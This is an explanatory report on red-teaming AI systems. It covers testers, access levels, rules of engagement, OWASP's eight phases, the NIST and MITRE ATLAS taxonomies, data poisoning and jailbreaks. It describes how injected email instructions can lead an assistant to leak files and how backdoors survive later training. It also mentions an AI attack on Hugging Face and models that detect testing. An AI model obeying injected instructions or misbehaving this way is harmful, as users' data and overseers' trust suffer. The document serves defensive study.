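# Cybersecurity red teaming of AI systems: current practice and the case for NIST-style best practices

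## What red teaming means in cybersecurity and in AI

Red teaming means attacking a system with its owner's permission, so that the owner can fix weaknesses before a real attacker exploits them. In cybersecurity, the target is an organisation's computers, networks and staff. In artificial intelligence, it is a model, such as the large language models behind chatbots, or a whole product that contains one. *AI Red-Teaming Design*, a survey of testing tools from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that AI developers now red-team their models routinely but in very different ways, with few established standards or best practices. People use the term "red teaming" in several senses, and whether a public body such as NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, should write best practices depends partly on which sense they mean.

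### From war games to computer networks

The military used the term first. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces it at least to the 1960s, when the US military had a red team stand in for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States. The underlying ideas are centuries older and come from warfare and religion. These military red teams tested plans and might never touch a computer. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) keeps this older sense, treating red teaming as a critical thinking exercise that can extend to how an organisation governs itself and to the assumptions behind a design.

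Calls for written guidance on red teaming also go back about two decades. The Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, wanted the most senior levels of the military to issue a rulebook or "best practices guide" for red teams, Inside Defense reported in *Board recommends DOD increase emphasis red teaming*. The board's report, *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities*, dates from September 2003.

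Computer security specialists practiced red teaming before they called it that. In 1971 the US Air Force hired James Anderson to run "tiger teams" against Multics, a forerunner of the Unix operating system. The CyberWire, a security news publisher, describes the method in Anderson's 1972 report as the basis of all penetration testing since. Other government computer scientists spent more than a decade trying to break into sensitive machines and, by the same account, succeeded every time.

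Security firms sell several kinds of test that customers easily confuse. Suppose a hospital wants to know how safe its patient records are. The simplest test it can buy is a vulnerability scan, in which software checks the hospital's machines for known flaws, such as a missing update, but nobody uses those flaws to break in. A person may review the results to remove false alarms.

In a penetration test, testers exploit the weaknesses they find to see how far an attacker could get and which data or business process would suffer, according to the widely used list of security controls from the Center for Internet Security (CIS). Testers work within limits of time, resources and skill, as NIST says in its own control on penetration testing, which the Center for Threat-Informed Defense reproduces in *NIST 800-53 CA-8*. A clean result therefore means that these testers failed within those limits,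 and an attacker with more time or resources might succeed.

A red team imitates a particular adversary. A hospital might worry about one extortion gang, for example, and the red team would then copy that gang's methods, perhaps including a phone call to the help desk, while the hospital's security staff try to notice and stop the attack. NIST's glossary entry for *red team* expects the team to demonstrate both what a successful attack would do and what works for the defenders. NIST adds in another entry, *Red Team Blue Team Approach*, that the defenders should typically face the attacks over a significant period, in a realistic setting and under agreed rules.

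The boundary between penetration testing and red teaming is blurred. NIST's catalogue, as reproduced by Open Security Architecture, lists red-team exercises as an optional addition to penetration testing. When a vendor offers "red teaming", it is worth asking whether any defenders will try to stop the simulated attack.

### What there is to attack in an AI system

An AI product includes more than a model. For example, an office assistant that reads an employee's email and can send messages for her is built around a language model, a program that receives text and produces text in reply. The model cannot open a mailbox on its own. Before each request, it receives standing instructions from the company's developers, such as to serve only staff and never reveal salaries.

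Now the employee asks what a supplier wrote about a late invoice. Ordinary software searches her mailbox and the shared drive and pastes the matching documents into the model's input, which then includes text that outsiders wrote. If she wants to reply, the model generates a request to use a tool, in this case a function that sends email, and ordinary code carries it out. Permissions determine whether that code can access only her mailbox or everyone's, and whether it saves a draft for her approval or sends the message immediately. All of this runs on a host computer in a network that also contains databases and stored passwords, which may have nothing to do with email.

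CSET uses much the same assistant to illustrate a threat model, which is a statement of who might attack, what they want, and what access, skill and resources they have. The attackers know something about the assistant and want private data. They hide instructions in an email, and the assistant follows them, fetching company data and sending it to the attackers. The model failed to distinguish a message from a command. But the attack also required the assistant to have permission to read company files and a tool that could email strangers without approval. Removing either would have stopped this version of the attack.

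An AI agent is a model that can act through tools. In agent hijacking, also called indirect prompt injection, an attacker places hostile instructions in material the agent reads, so that it acts for the attacker. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who words an input so that the model produces something its developer trained it to refuse. Data poisoning means tampering with the material a model learns from while it is being trained, so that the finished model makes errors or misbehaves when it meets a trigger the attacker chose. Model theft means copying the model itself, after which the thief can run it without the developer's controls.

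Sinha, Grimes and colleagues argue in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (2025) that a team that tests only the model, or only the conventional software, fails to imitate a real adversary, because attackers exploit the weakest part of a system whether or not it is AI. They also point out that parts that are safe on their own can be unsafe in combination, and that a system can be secure despite an insecure part if the right controls surround it. Such controls matter in practice for AI because many of the best-known weaknesses in models have no known fix. Giving models tools increases the risk further. Microsoft's AI red team observed in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) that the higher privileges of agents expand both the openings for an attack and its impact.

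Three US agencies, including NIST's AI centre, took a similar view in guidance issued in October 2026 on the environments in which companies test AI agents. They called on security teams to assess the model together with its harness (the software that connects a model to its tools), the host and the wider network, according to Johnson (2026) in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*.

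### Attacks on AI, attacks with AI, and offensive content

The term "AI red teaming" covers two security questions. One is whether someone can attack the AI system. The other is whether someone can use the system to attack others, or whether it might do so on its own.

The office assistant shows how much the two kinds of test differ. A team testing the assistant's defences sends it malicious emails and counts a success when it leaks company data. A team testing how useful the underlying model would be to criminals gives it a practice network to attack and measures how far it gets, or how much it helps a person trying to break in. Engineers respond to failed defences by revisiting the permissions and filters, but if the model proves good at hacking, the developer has to consider who should have access to it at all.

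The distinction dates back to at least 2018, when *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* named two subjects as especially suitable for red teaming: AI-assisted cyber offence and defence, and adversarial machine learning, the study of how to fool or corrupt systems that learn from data. NIST's AI centre now covers both. The page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists both guidelines for securing AI systems and evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, such as those in cybersecurity.

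A reassuring test of a model's hacking ability does not show that the system using it is secure, or vice versa. A model too weak to hack anything can still give a stranger who emails it access to the user's mailbox, and a well-defended assistant may run on a model with expert hacking skills. Jailbreaks can involve both risks, because a user who gets around a model's refusals has attacked the AI system and, if they wanted help with a break-in, is also using it to attack someone else.

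In much red teaming of AI, testers try to make a model produce slurs, encourage self-harm or describe violence, which need not put any network at risk. *Organization Matters* (2025), a study of red teaming inside organisations that develop generative AI, distinguishes three activities that share the name: testing for cyber vulnerabilities, auditing for discrimination, and content moderation. These activities need different expertise. A penetration tester can contribute little to work on psychosocial harms, for which Sinha and colleagues recommend psychologists or sociologists. They also recommend protecting the testers, because prolonged exposure to disturbing output can harm them.

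### How the term came to mean prompting

Many people associate "AI red teaming" with typing trick requests into a chatbot. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean?* (Jessica Ji, 2023) explains how this association arose. AI developers borrowed the term from cybersecurity, where it implied breaking into systems. Most people outside the companies had no access to a model's inner workings, but anyone could type requests into a chatbot, and the results attracted attention.

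Public events then strengthened this association. In August 2023 the White House co-hosted a competition at DEF CON, a hacker conference, where thousands of people signed up to test eight language models. The challenges included getting a model to confidently give a wrong answer to a maths problem or to reveal a fake credit card number. Announcements that expert "red teams" had tested systems such as OpenAI's GPT-4 had the same effect. Ji objected that this narrow meaning leaves out AI systems that do not take language as input and favours safety (less harm from misuse or malfunction) over security (defence against malicious actors).

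Commercial pressure probably helped. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes large financial, reputational and regulatory incentives for companies to control their generative products, and embarrassing output is the failure customers see.

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI defined AI red teaming broadly, as "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system", with examples that ranged from discriminatory outputs to misuse. Feffer and colleagues objected that this definition doesn't specify which risks testers should look for, who should take part or how to report the results. They examined six public exercises, five by AI companies and one at DEF CON, and found that goals, methods and disclosure varied. They concluded that offering red teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater". President Trump later rescinded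 the order, but people continued to use the term loosely.

CSET's researchers returned to DEF CON a year after the first competition. *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that "AI red-teaming" had come to commonly mean testing a model with adversarial prompts, and that people there implicitly treated attacks on the model and its surrounding software as a separate category. The paper argues that neither kind of test can replace the other because they assess different things.

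That impression comes from talks and conversations at one conference, but the research literature shows the same split. Sinha and colleagues cite a review of 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams. All of the AI papers described an attack on an AI component, and none reported scanning for flaws or exploiting conventional software. None of the cyber papers reported an attack on an AI component. Published papers are an imperfect guide to what teams do at work, and some large companies never fitted the pattern. Microsoft's team began with traditional security flaws and later widened its scope. By 2023, Google had described tests for model theft and for backdoors, the hidden triggers that poisoning can leave behind.

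Researchers disagree about whether AI red teaming and cyber red teaming should merge. Sinha and colleagues want AI red teaming to become a branch of cyber red teaming and adopt its rules of engagement, the written agreement on what testers may attack and when they must stop. They acknowledge an opposing camp, which holds that AI is fundamentally different from other software and that cybersecurity would impose the wrong structure on a rapidly changing field. Members of that camp have proposed separate centres for reporting AI flaws and separate reward schemes for finding them. The argument for merging looks strong for an assistant with tools and permissions, but it is much weaker for a chatbot without them, whose worst failure is offensive text.

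### NIST, voluntary guidance and "super intelligence"

NIST, part of the US Department of Commerce, publishes measurement science, standards and guidance, most of it voluntary. Voluntary guidance gains legal force only when others adopt it, as when a legislature refers to it in a statute or a bank writes it into the contract with its AI supplier. A NIST document on red teaming could therefore shape what customers expect without requiring any developer to run a test.

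The NIST centre that tests advanced AI has had three names. It began as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned it into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. NIST (2025) announced that CAISI would stay within NIST and act as industry's main point of contact in government for testing commercial AI. By mid-October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Its work has continued through these changes. NIST's news pages show a joint test with the centre's British counterpart under the first name, evaluations of the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models under the second, and a draft on measuring uplift under the third. Uplift is how much better people do a task with an AI system than with the other tools they have.

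The newest name matches the vocabulary of the White House's executive order of 29 September 2026, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). The order directs federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "super intelligence" and "SI" on websites, in reports and in other non-statutory documents. It also gave the president's science and technology assistant 60 days to propose legislation on a federal definition. In *AI by any other name*, the lawyer Jennifer Dickey explains that SI for now covers the same systems as the existing legal definition of AI, and that nobody has to rewrite old regulations or contracts.

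When a NIST document refers to red-teaming an "SI system", the system may be an ordinary office assistant that reads email. The new term is easy to misread because researchers use "superintelligence" for a machine far more capable than any human, and federal usage does not imply that level of capability.

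## Who does the testing and how an engagement is organised

Several groups may test an office assistant like the one described above. The company that trained the underlying model has its own red team, and the company that built the product may have another. Either can hire specialists. Government institutes test some of the most capable models, and members of the public look for flaws in return for rewards. These groups see different parts of the system and have different incentives to find or overlook a serious flaw.

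### Kinds of tester

Developers' own teams have the most access, including to material that outsiders have to negotiate to see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes what OpenAI agreed to show staff of Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, over six weeks from December 2026. This includes at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, the raw "chain of thought" that models generate before answering, transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents setting out the case for a model's safety. In-house testers can work with such material for as long as their employer allows, and can repeat a test whenever the model changes. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body for AI developers, describes two stages of internal assessment, one of what a model can do and one of whether the safeguards work.

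The weakness of in-house testing is that the testers have a conflict of interest, since a serious finding can delay a launch their employer wants. Rumman Chowdhury, who runs Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop covered in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

A corporate product-security team tests the products its company sells, regardless of who trained the underlying model. Microsoft's AI red team is the best-documented example. By October 2024 it had carried out more than 80 operations covering over 100 products, and its January 2025 paper drew eight lessons and five case studies from them. In one case, an AI application for processing video was vulnerable because it used an outdated piece of ordinary software, which a team that only typed prompts into the model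 would have missed. Microsoft's team also found that simple attacks often work as well as mathematically sophisticated ones.

Microsoft was releasing AI products faster than people could test them by hand, so the team built PyRIT, a free programming framework that automates part of the work. The team still wanted humans to make judgements that need subject expertise or knowledge of a particular culture. The paper describes the team's experience but gives no failure rate, so a buyer cannot use it to estimate how often AI products have serious flaws. Microsoft has continued to develop PyRIT. Agent Security Index's *The best AI red teaming tools in 2026* (2026) lists version 1.1.0, released in September 2026, and recommends PyRIT to red teams that want to script attacks lasting several turns of conversation.

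Hired specialists give a company skills it lacks, but only while the company is paying them. Scale AI, for example, sells this kind of testing. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) describes a method in which the tester and client first agree on what counts as a violation. The testers then use the model as attackers would, as a coding agent that writes and runs programs, and cyber experts judge whether the result is dangerous. Across 1,849 prompts, the leading model with downloadable weights produced a violation 44% of the time, while every closed model from the leading developers stayed below 16%.

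A specialist firm needs findings to justify its fee, but it also needs repeat business. Buyers can find it hard to compare offers. Only one of the six commercial products that Agent Security Index covers has public prices, with paid plans at $149 and $1,499 a month. The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a nonprofit foundation that publishes guidance on software security, provides criteria for choosing red-teaming vendors and tools on its *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation* page.

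Government institutes have no product to sell. They depend on the developer's cooperation for what they can see, unless it has published its model's weights, the numbers that training produced. DeepSeek publishes its weights, so the US centre that evaluated its models did not need the company's permission to obtain them. Some institutes also write guidance for other testers. The Japan AI Safety Institute's *Guide to Red Teaming Methodology on AI Safety* (2025) sets out a full method. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which includes nine national governments and the European Union, has also published guidance for outside evaluators, but its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) explicitly excludes red-team testing.

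In a public bug bounty, a company pays anyone who reports a valid flaw. Bounty hunters usually have only the same access to the product as a customer. They choose their own hours and earn nothing from a search that fails, which favours flaws that are quick to demonstrate. A bounty or a public attack competition can attract far more people than any company could employ. A bounty can also give participants legal protection, which matters because Sinha and colleagues report that the usage policies of leading AI providers often do not protect good-faith security research.

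### What testers can conclude from different levels of access

In a black-box test, testers know only what an ordinary user or outside attacker could find out. They send inputs and observe outputs. In a white-box test, they have access to the system's internals, including the source code, the standing instructions and the model's weights. Grey-box access is anything in between. A company might hand over user accounts, a diagram of the system and its activity logs, but not the weights.

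Suppose black-box testers send the office assistant a hundred hostile emails, and one gets it to leak a file. They have shown that a stranger could do the same, which the company can't easily dismiss. If all hundred emails fail, the testers learn much less, because they can't tell why. The model may have ignored the hidden instructions, or a filter may have deleted the emails before the model received them, in which case different wording might get through.

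Grey-box testers can check the logs to see which control stopped the attack. CSET (2025) proposes that tests of a model's guardrails always include a version without them for comparison, which usually only the developer can supply. But extra access can make an attack look easier than it is. An attack that relies on reading the assistant's standing instructions is less worrying if real attackers cannot obtain them.

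White-box testers can search systematically for the inputs most likely to cause a failure, and can check whether a safeguard would survive an attacker who knew exactly how it worked. If they fail to break the system, that is stronger evidence of security, though not proof. Having the weights does not mean that testers understand the model. Sinha and colleagues note that researchers still know AI models mainly through their inputs and outputs, and often cannot explain why a particular failure occurred. White-box testing is also the realistic choice for downloadable models, because attackers have the weights too.

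The timing of outside testing also matters. Until recently, outside evaluators often saw only the final version of a model, shortly before its public release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught incidents like the 2026 attack by OpenAI's systems on Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, because the trouble arose much earlier in development. Apollo, an AI safety organisation, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on the model, and that a model may recognise when someone is testing it. Apollo has an interest in this argument, since it wants to do the embedded work it recommends. But its point about timing still holds, because testers cannot find a problem that occurred only in an earlier version of a model by examining a later one.

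Testers who are given access to a company's model weights or unpublished methods could leak them or have them stolen. Developers therefore have a legitimate reason to limit access, but they can also use this risk as an excuse to limit it unnecessarily.

### What rules of engagement must settle

Sinha and colleagues set out the duties of the two sides in pairs because, they argue, red teaming fails when either side cannot hold the other to account. Their list is slightly condensed below.

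| Matter | Duties of the host organisation | Duties of the red team |
|---|---|---|
| Goals and scope | Define the scope, the outcomes it wants, the attackers it considers most important and the evidence it needs to make fixes | Advise from experience, put the host's goals first, and keep to the rules and the chosen attackers |
| Legal protection | Give reasonable protection to good-faith testing, through bug bounties and research exemptions | Act in good faith and stay within the agreed bounds |
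| Disclosure | Establish a policy and allow publication after a grace period | Report flaws in line with that policy |
| Coordination with others affected | Decide who is responsible, follow the established process if it is the host, and keep the team informed | Follow the process if responsible, and otherwise consider asking about progress |

Scope needs particular care with AI products because one product often depends on several companies. The office assistant's maker can authorise an attack on its own software, but not on the company that runs the underlying model or the supplier whose emails the assistant reads. The rules should name these third parties and list what testers must leave alone. They must also cover when to stop and how to contain the test.

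A second difficulty is deciding what counts as a success. Reading a protected database in a conventional penetration test is clearly a break-in, but when the target is a language model, client and tester may disagree about whether a piece of code is a harmless exercise or a usable weapon. Oathout and colleagues point out that coding is one of the most common legitimate uses of AI, and they also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. If client and tester don't agree on a definition of success before the results arrive, the client has an incentive to argue for a narrower one.

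Transluce's agreement with OpenAI covers other matters that can cause trouble. Transluce needs OpenAI's approval for the people it sends, and OpenAI can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce may ask for more access during the work, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Disputes go first to a contact at the company, then to its executives and to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also approach the committee directly. OpenAI sees the report before publication and may request the removal of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, but the committee will receive the full findings.

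The duties in the table do not cover who chooses the testers, who pays them or who settles disputes over access. These questions matter more when the public is supposed to rely on the result than when a company hires a red team for its own information.

### An engagement in eight phases

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published in October, divides the work into eight phases. OWASP's earlier *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) divided it by what testers examine: the model, its implementation, the infrastructure and the system's behaviour while running. NeuralTrust (2026), a security vendor that contributed to the manual, described each phase in July, when a draft was open for public comment. To see how the phases fit together, suppose the maker of the office assistant wants to let it send email without asking the user first, and hires a red team to test the new version.

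The work begins with *planning*. The company explains its concerns, chiefly that a stranger could use the assistant to steal files, and the two sides agree on objectives, people and rules of engagement. Many AI red teams seem to rush this stage. In a review that Sinha and colleagues cite, none of the 99 papers on AI red teams reported a pre-engagement stage. CSET warns that the testers' expertise may not match the goals, and that most exercises test a model in isolation. A team of prompt writers would be a poor choice here, because the new risk comes from the email tool.

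In *reconnaissance*, the testers use whatever access the rules allow to learn about the assistant's design, behaviour and defences. They may be able to infer which family of models it uses from how it refuses unsafe requests. If they guess wrong, they will look for weaknesses that the assistant does not have. With grey-box access, the company could tell them the model family, which would leave more time for attacks but would not show how much a real attacker could have discovered.

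In *attack surface mapping*, the testers turn that picture into a test plan. They map every point where someone could reach or influence the assistant, including the mailbox, the shared drive and any other service it exchanges data with. They mark where material from outsiders enters parts of the system that the company trusts, then match known types of attack to each point. The usual mistake is to leave out one of these points. CSET gives the example of an app that exchanges data with a weather service or a search engine, where tests of the language model alone will not reveal weaknesses that emerge from those connections.

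The team then carries out the attacks, in the phase called *exploitation*. According to NeuralTrust, these can include prompt injection, jailbreaks, poisoning of training data or of the documents a system retrieves, copying the model, and attacks hidden in images, audio or generated code. The team should produce a set of working attacks, described in enough detail for someone else to repeat them. A common problem is using a tool designed to test for a different risk. In CSET's example, a tool that tries to trick an assistant into emailing secrets is little help in finding out whether the same assistant might destroy digital infrastructure on its own while serving a well-meaning user. Teams can also focus on a clever attack on the model when there is an easier way to reach the same files.

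After an attack succeeds once, the testers move to the *persistence* phase, where they check whether the attacker can keep control. An assistant that remembers previous conversations might store a hostile instruction and follow it again in a later one. The testers also check whether they can push the assistant into actions that its permissions should rule out. They will miss damage that carries over between attempts if they restore a clean copy of the assistant after each one, as automated tests may do for convenience. If they do not restore a clean copy at the end of testing, their own attack may remain in the assistant.

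*Impact assessment* estimates the consequences of the confirmed attacks: which data the attacker could reach, how far the damage could spread, and how severe each finding is on a consistent scale. Sinha and colleagues cite criticism that jailbreak research has pursued small gains in attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach a defined goal, at the expense of assessing impact. An attack on the assistant that exposes the payroll once in fifty attempts deserves more attention than one that reveals harmless information every time.

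For *reporting*, the team turns its evidence into reproducible scores and explanations for executives, engineers and compliance staff. The most common error comes later, when readers take "we red-teamed it" to mean "it is safe". CSET describes a red-team result as a snapshot under specific conditions, which can prove that a weakness exists but not that there are none. A useful report on the assistant would therefore state the version tested, its permissions and the time available for testing, so that readers don't apply the result to a later version.

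*Remediation* begins with the confirmed attacks and should end with changes to the system. NeuralTrust describes pairing each attack with a way to detect it, adding the attack to the tests that run automatically when engineers change the software, and passing it to the staff who monitor for intrusions. Engineers may block only the exact email the testers used and leave the general weakness in place. If nobody knows how to fix the model itself, the company can still require the user's approval before the assistant emails a stranger, but it would then give up part of the feature it wanted to launch.

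According to CSET's account of its December 2024 workshop, participants agreed that no best practices existed for AI red teaming. The manual partly fills that gap. It usefully covers both the model and the software around it, but it is only weeks old, so there has been little time to learn whether teams that follow it find more serious flaws than teams that do not. Vendors helped write it, and the appendix includes NeuralTrust's own jailbreak technique. That is not a fault in itself, but it does make the manual partly a showcase for its contributors.

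### The dispute over a few outside evaluators

Anthropic and OpenAI use a small group of nonprofits and private research organisations, including METR and Redwood Research, to test their most advanced models and respond to incidents. Johnson reports that critics think the developers rely too heavily on these groups. The critics describe the groups as little known and ask why the developers do not use established cybersecurity or incident-response firms. The federal guidance of October 2026 encourages developers to be more open to independent auditors, who would assess their controls and monitoring for tests of AI agents.

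The counterargument is that few people have the right expertise. The Frontier Model Forum cites added expertise and independence of method as reasons to use outside assessors. The split in the research literature weakens both groups' claim to expertise, since neither reported attacking the other's kind of target. An experienced network-security firm may well be the better choice for checking whether a test environment can stop a model from reaching the internet, but it would probably be a poor choice for judging whether a model's reasoning shows signs of deception.

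The two groups are also starting to merge. Agent Security Index lists the AI red-teaming company SPLX under the security firm Zscaler, and notes that CrowdStrike, another large security firm, has announced a deal for Dreadnode. Developers are buying testers too, and Promptfoo, a widely used open-source testing tool, is now part of OpenAI. Independent expertise may therefore remain scarce even if expertise overall becomes more common.

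Funding is one obstacle to assessors' independence. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. An article in Tech Policy Press argues that philanthropy, which has helped fund such work, is too unpredictable to support it at scale, and proposes that the leading developers contribute to a common fund. A pooled fund would make it harder for one company to punish a critical assessor by withdrawing its money, though assessors would still depend financially on the industry they assess.

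Access has been more contentious. In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. In November the company announced the first phase, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their work covers model alignment, safeguards and monitoring, which is broader than cybersecurity, but a security red team would face the same questions about access. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months.

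Critics said the terms fell well short of the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes, that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

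Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and OpenAI's voluntary decision to let them in, but agreed that the company had not met Altman's commitment. By early December, the limits on access looked likely to affect the results. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definitive finding.

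A famous security firm would face the same restrictions as a small nonprofit if it signed the same agreement, so switching assessors would not solve this problem. A right to publish the restrictions helps more. Apollo secured the right to explain the conditions and limitations of its work, and Transluce will report which access requests OpenAI granted or refused and how those decisions affected Transluce's conclusions. Readers can then tell whether an assessor that found nothing had enough access to look thoroughly.

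## What security red teams attack in an AI system

Before attacking the office assistant, a red team has to work out where an attacker could interfere with it and what they could achieve there. An attacker might tamper with the model during training, type requests into the finished product, or leave a document for the assistant to find. Each route requires different access and different defences. The two main public references for this work are a taxonomy, or structured classification, from NIST and a catalogue of attackers' techniques from MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the US government.

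### NIST's taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) is the current edition, which NIST numbers AI 100-2e2025. It covers predictive AI, such as a spam filter, separately from generative AI, such as a chatbot. For each kind, it classifies attacks by the stage of the system's life at which they happen, the attacker's goal, what the attacker can control, and how much the attacker knows.

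An attack takes place during either training or deployment. The stage affects who can run a test, because a red team that arrives after a model is finished can no longer interfere with its training and can only look for signs that someone else did.

An attacker who targets *availability* tries to make the office assistant slow or useless for its owners. One who targets *integrity* tries to make it do its job wrongly, for instance by misreporting what a contract says. One who targets *privacy* seeks the private data that the assistant holds or learned from, or secrets about the model itself, such as its weights. A traditional security specialist would class those model secrets under confidentiality. For generative AI, NIST adds *misuse*, where the attacker gets around the owner's restrictions on the system's output, for example with a jailbreak.

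For generative AI, the taxonomy names four things that an attacker might control.

| NIST's term | What the attacker controls | Example for the office assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Training data control | Some of the material the model learns from | Changing a web page that a developer later collects |
| Model control | The model's parameters | Publishing an altered model for others to download |
| Query access | Requests to the model | Using the assistant as an ordinary employee would |
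| Resource control | Material the model reads while working | Sending the employee an email |

Attackers, like testers, may have anything from full knowledge of a system (white-box) to little or none (black-box). NIST classes adaptive attacks, which are designed around a target's defences, as white-box. It says the main reason to study white-box attacks is to prepare for the worst-case adversary. Black-box attacks are the most practical because they need only the interface that everyone uses.

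The 2025 edition also introduced an index, which NIST said would allow precise references to attacks. Indirect prompt injection, for example, has the code NISTAML.015. The field's vocabulary is loose, but two red teams that use the same code can be fairly sure they mean the same technique. A reader can't tell from the code what harm an attack did, because the same technique can appear under several goals. Indirect prompt injection is listed under availability, integrity and privacy, and injection by the user is listed under those three and misuse. A report therefore needs to give the goal along with the code.

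The taxonomy also covers only part of a red team's job. Vassilev and colleagues cover attacks that exploit the way AI systems learn from data, and leave attacks on the underlying computers to existing cybersecurity taxonomies. A team that used the index as its whole test plan would not test whether an attacker could log in with a stolen password.

### The 2026 draft and MITRE ATLAS

On 9 November 2026 NIST published a draft of the next edition, SP 2400-102. Hamin and colleagues (2026) keep the title and axes but change "AI" to "SI" to match the new federal vocabulary. The main substantive change is the attention to agents. The 2025 edition covered agent security in two paragraphs and described research on it as still in its early stages. The draft focuses on attacks on agents and adds a separate index of them, according to NIST's November 2026 bulletin. The public can comment until 18 December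 2026, so the new entries may still change. A red team that cites them in a report or contract before then should say it is using the draft.

NIST offers both editions as a common language for later standards and practice guides. The editions help a team describe an attack but don't provide a test method.

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue records the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, along with mitigations and case studies. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a project with 16 companies, including Microsoft, JPMorganChase and CrowdStrike, that added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies. MITRE now updates ATLAS monthly, whereas NIST took over a year between editions. Users can also filter techniques by maturity to separate established threats from emerging ones, which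 helps a team that has only three weeks choose among several dozen techniques.

Outside companies propose much of the content in ATLAS, and some of them sell protection against the attacks they describe. Zenity, which sells security for AI agents, worked with MITRE on 14 agent techniques added to the catalogue in October 2025. Those entries may well be sound, since vendors see many attacks, but the number of entries on a subject is a poor measure of how often real attackers use those techniques.

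MITRE also maintains ATT&CK, a much older catalogue of attacks on conventional computers and networks. Version 20, released on 13 October 2026, added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents, according to the Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). Cyber red teams that plan their work from ATT&CK will now find attacks on AI in it, which may help narrow the split between the two kinds of team.

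### Training data and the supply chain

Developers train large models on more text than anyone could check. Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that a model with 520 billion parameters might need 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of text, to make the best use of its computing power. Much of this text comes from the open web. Some publishers of training datasets distribute a list of web addresses instead of the pages. An attacker may be able to buy some of the domains on the list and replace their content before the next developer downloads it.

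Poisoning attacks of this kind usually target the model's integrity. An attacker might plant a backdoor that makes the finished model drop its refusals when a prompt contains a particular phrase, or might cause a coding model to suggest insecure code. Research suggests that poisoning a fairly small share of the training data can be enough. Attackers can also target the smaller sets of examples and human ratings that developers use to shape a model's behaviour after initial training, because developers may gather these from many people.

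An attacker may find it easier to publish a poisoned model and wait for someone to build a product on it. Researchers have shown that a backdoor can survive further training by the model's new owner, even safety training. The maker of the office assistant could therefore inherit a flaw that it would probably not notice in normal use.

The maker's red team cannot poison another company's model, but it can trace where the model and any additional training data came from, who could have changed them on the way, and whether anyone checked them. If the maker trains the model further on its own documents, the team can poison a copy of those documents and train a test version on it. The team should then record how much data it changed, how often the trigger works, how often the same behaviour appears without the trigger, and whether further training removes it. A backdoor that also activates without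 its trigger is less dangerous because the owner is more likely to discover it.

The basic protection is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. The publisher releases the hash, and the downloader checks the file against it. This detects a web page that was replaced after the publisher made the list, but not one that was malicious from the beginning. Filters can remove some poisoned material, though finding it in a very large dataset is hard. NIST therefore also suggests treating the model as an untrusted component and limiting the damage its output could do. The poisoning attacks on generative AI that Vassilev and colleagues describe come mostly from research, so it is hard to say how common they are outside the laboratory.

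### The model

Anyone with an account can attack a deployed model by sending it requests. In a jailbreak, the attacker tries to misuse the model, and manual jailbreaks tend to exploit one of two weaknesses in safety training. First, developers train the model to refuse across a narrower range of inputs than it can understand, so it may answer a harmful request in an unusual form that it would refuse in plain English. Second, they train it both to follow instructions and to refuse some of them, and an attacker can write a request that makes these aims conflict.

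Attackers can also automate the search for inputs that defeat a model's refusals. They can use the internals of a downloadable model to guide the search, and some of the inputs they find also work on closed models. This is one reason keeping a model's weights secret protects it less than a developer might expect.

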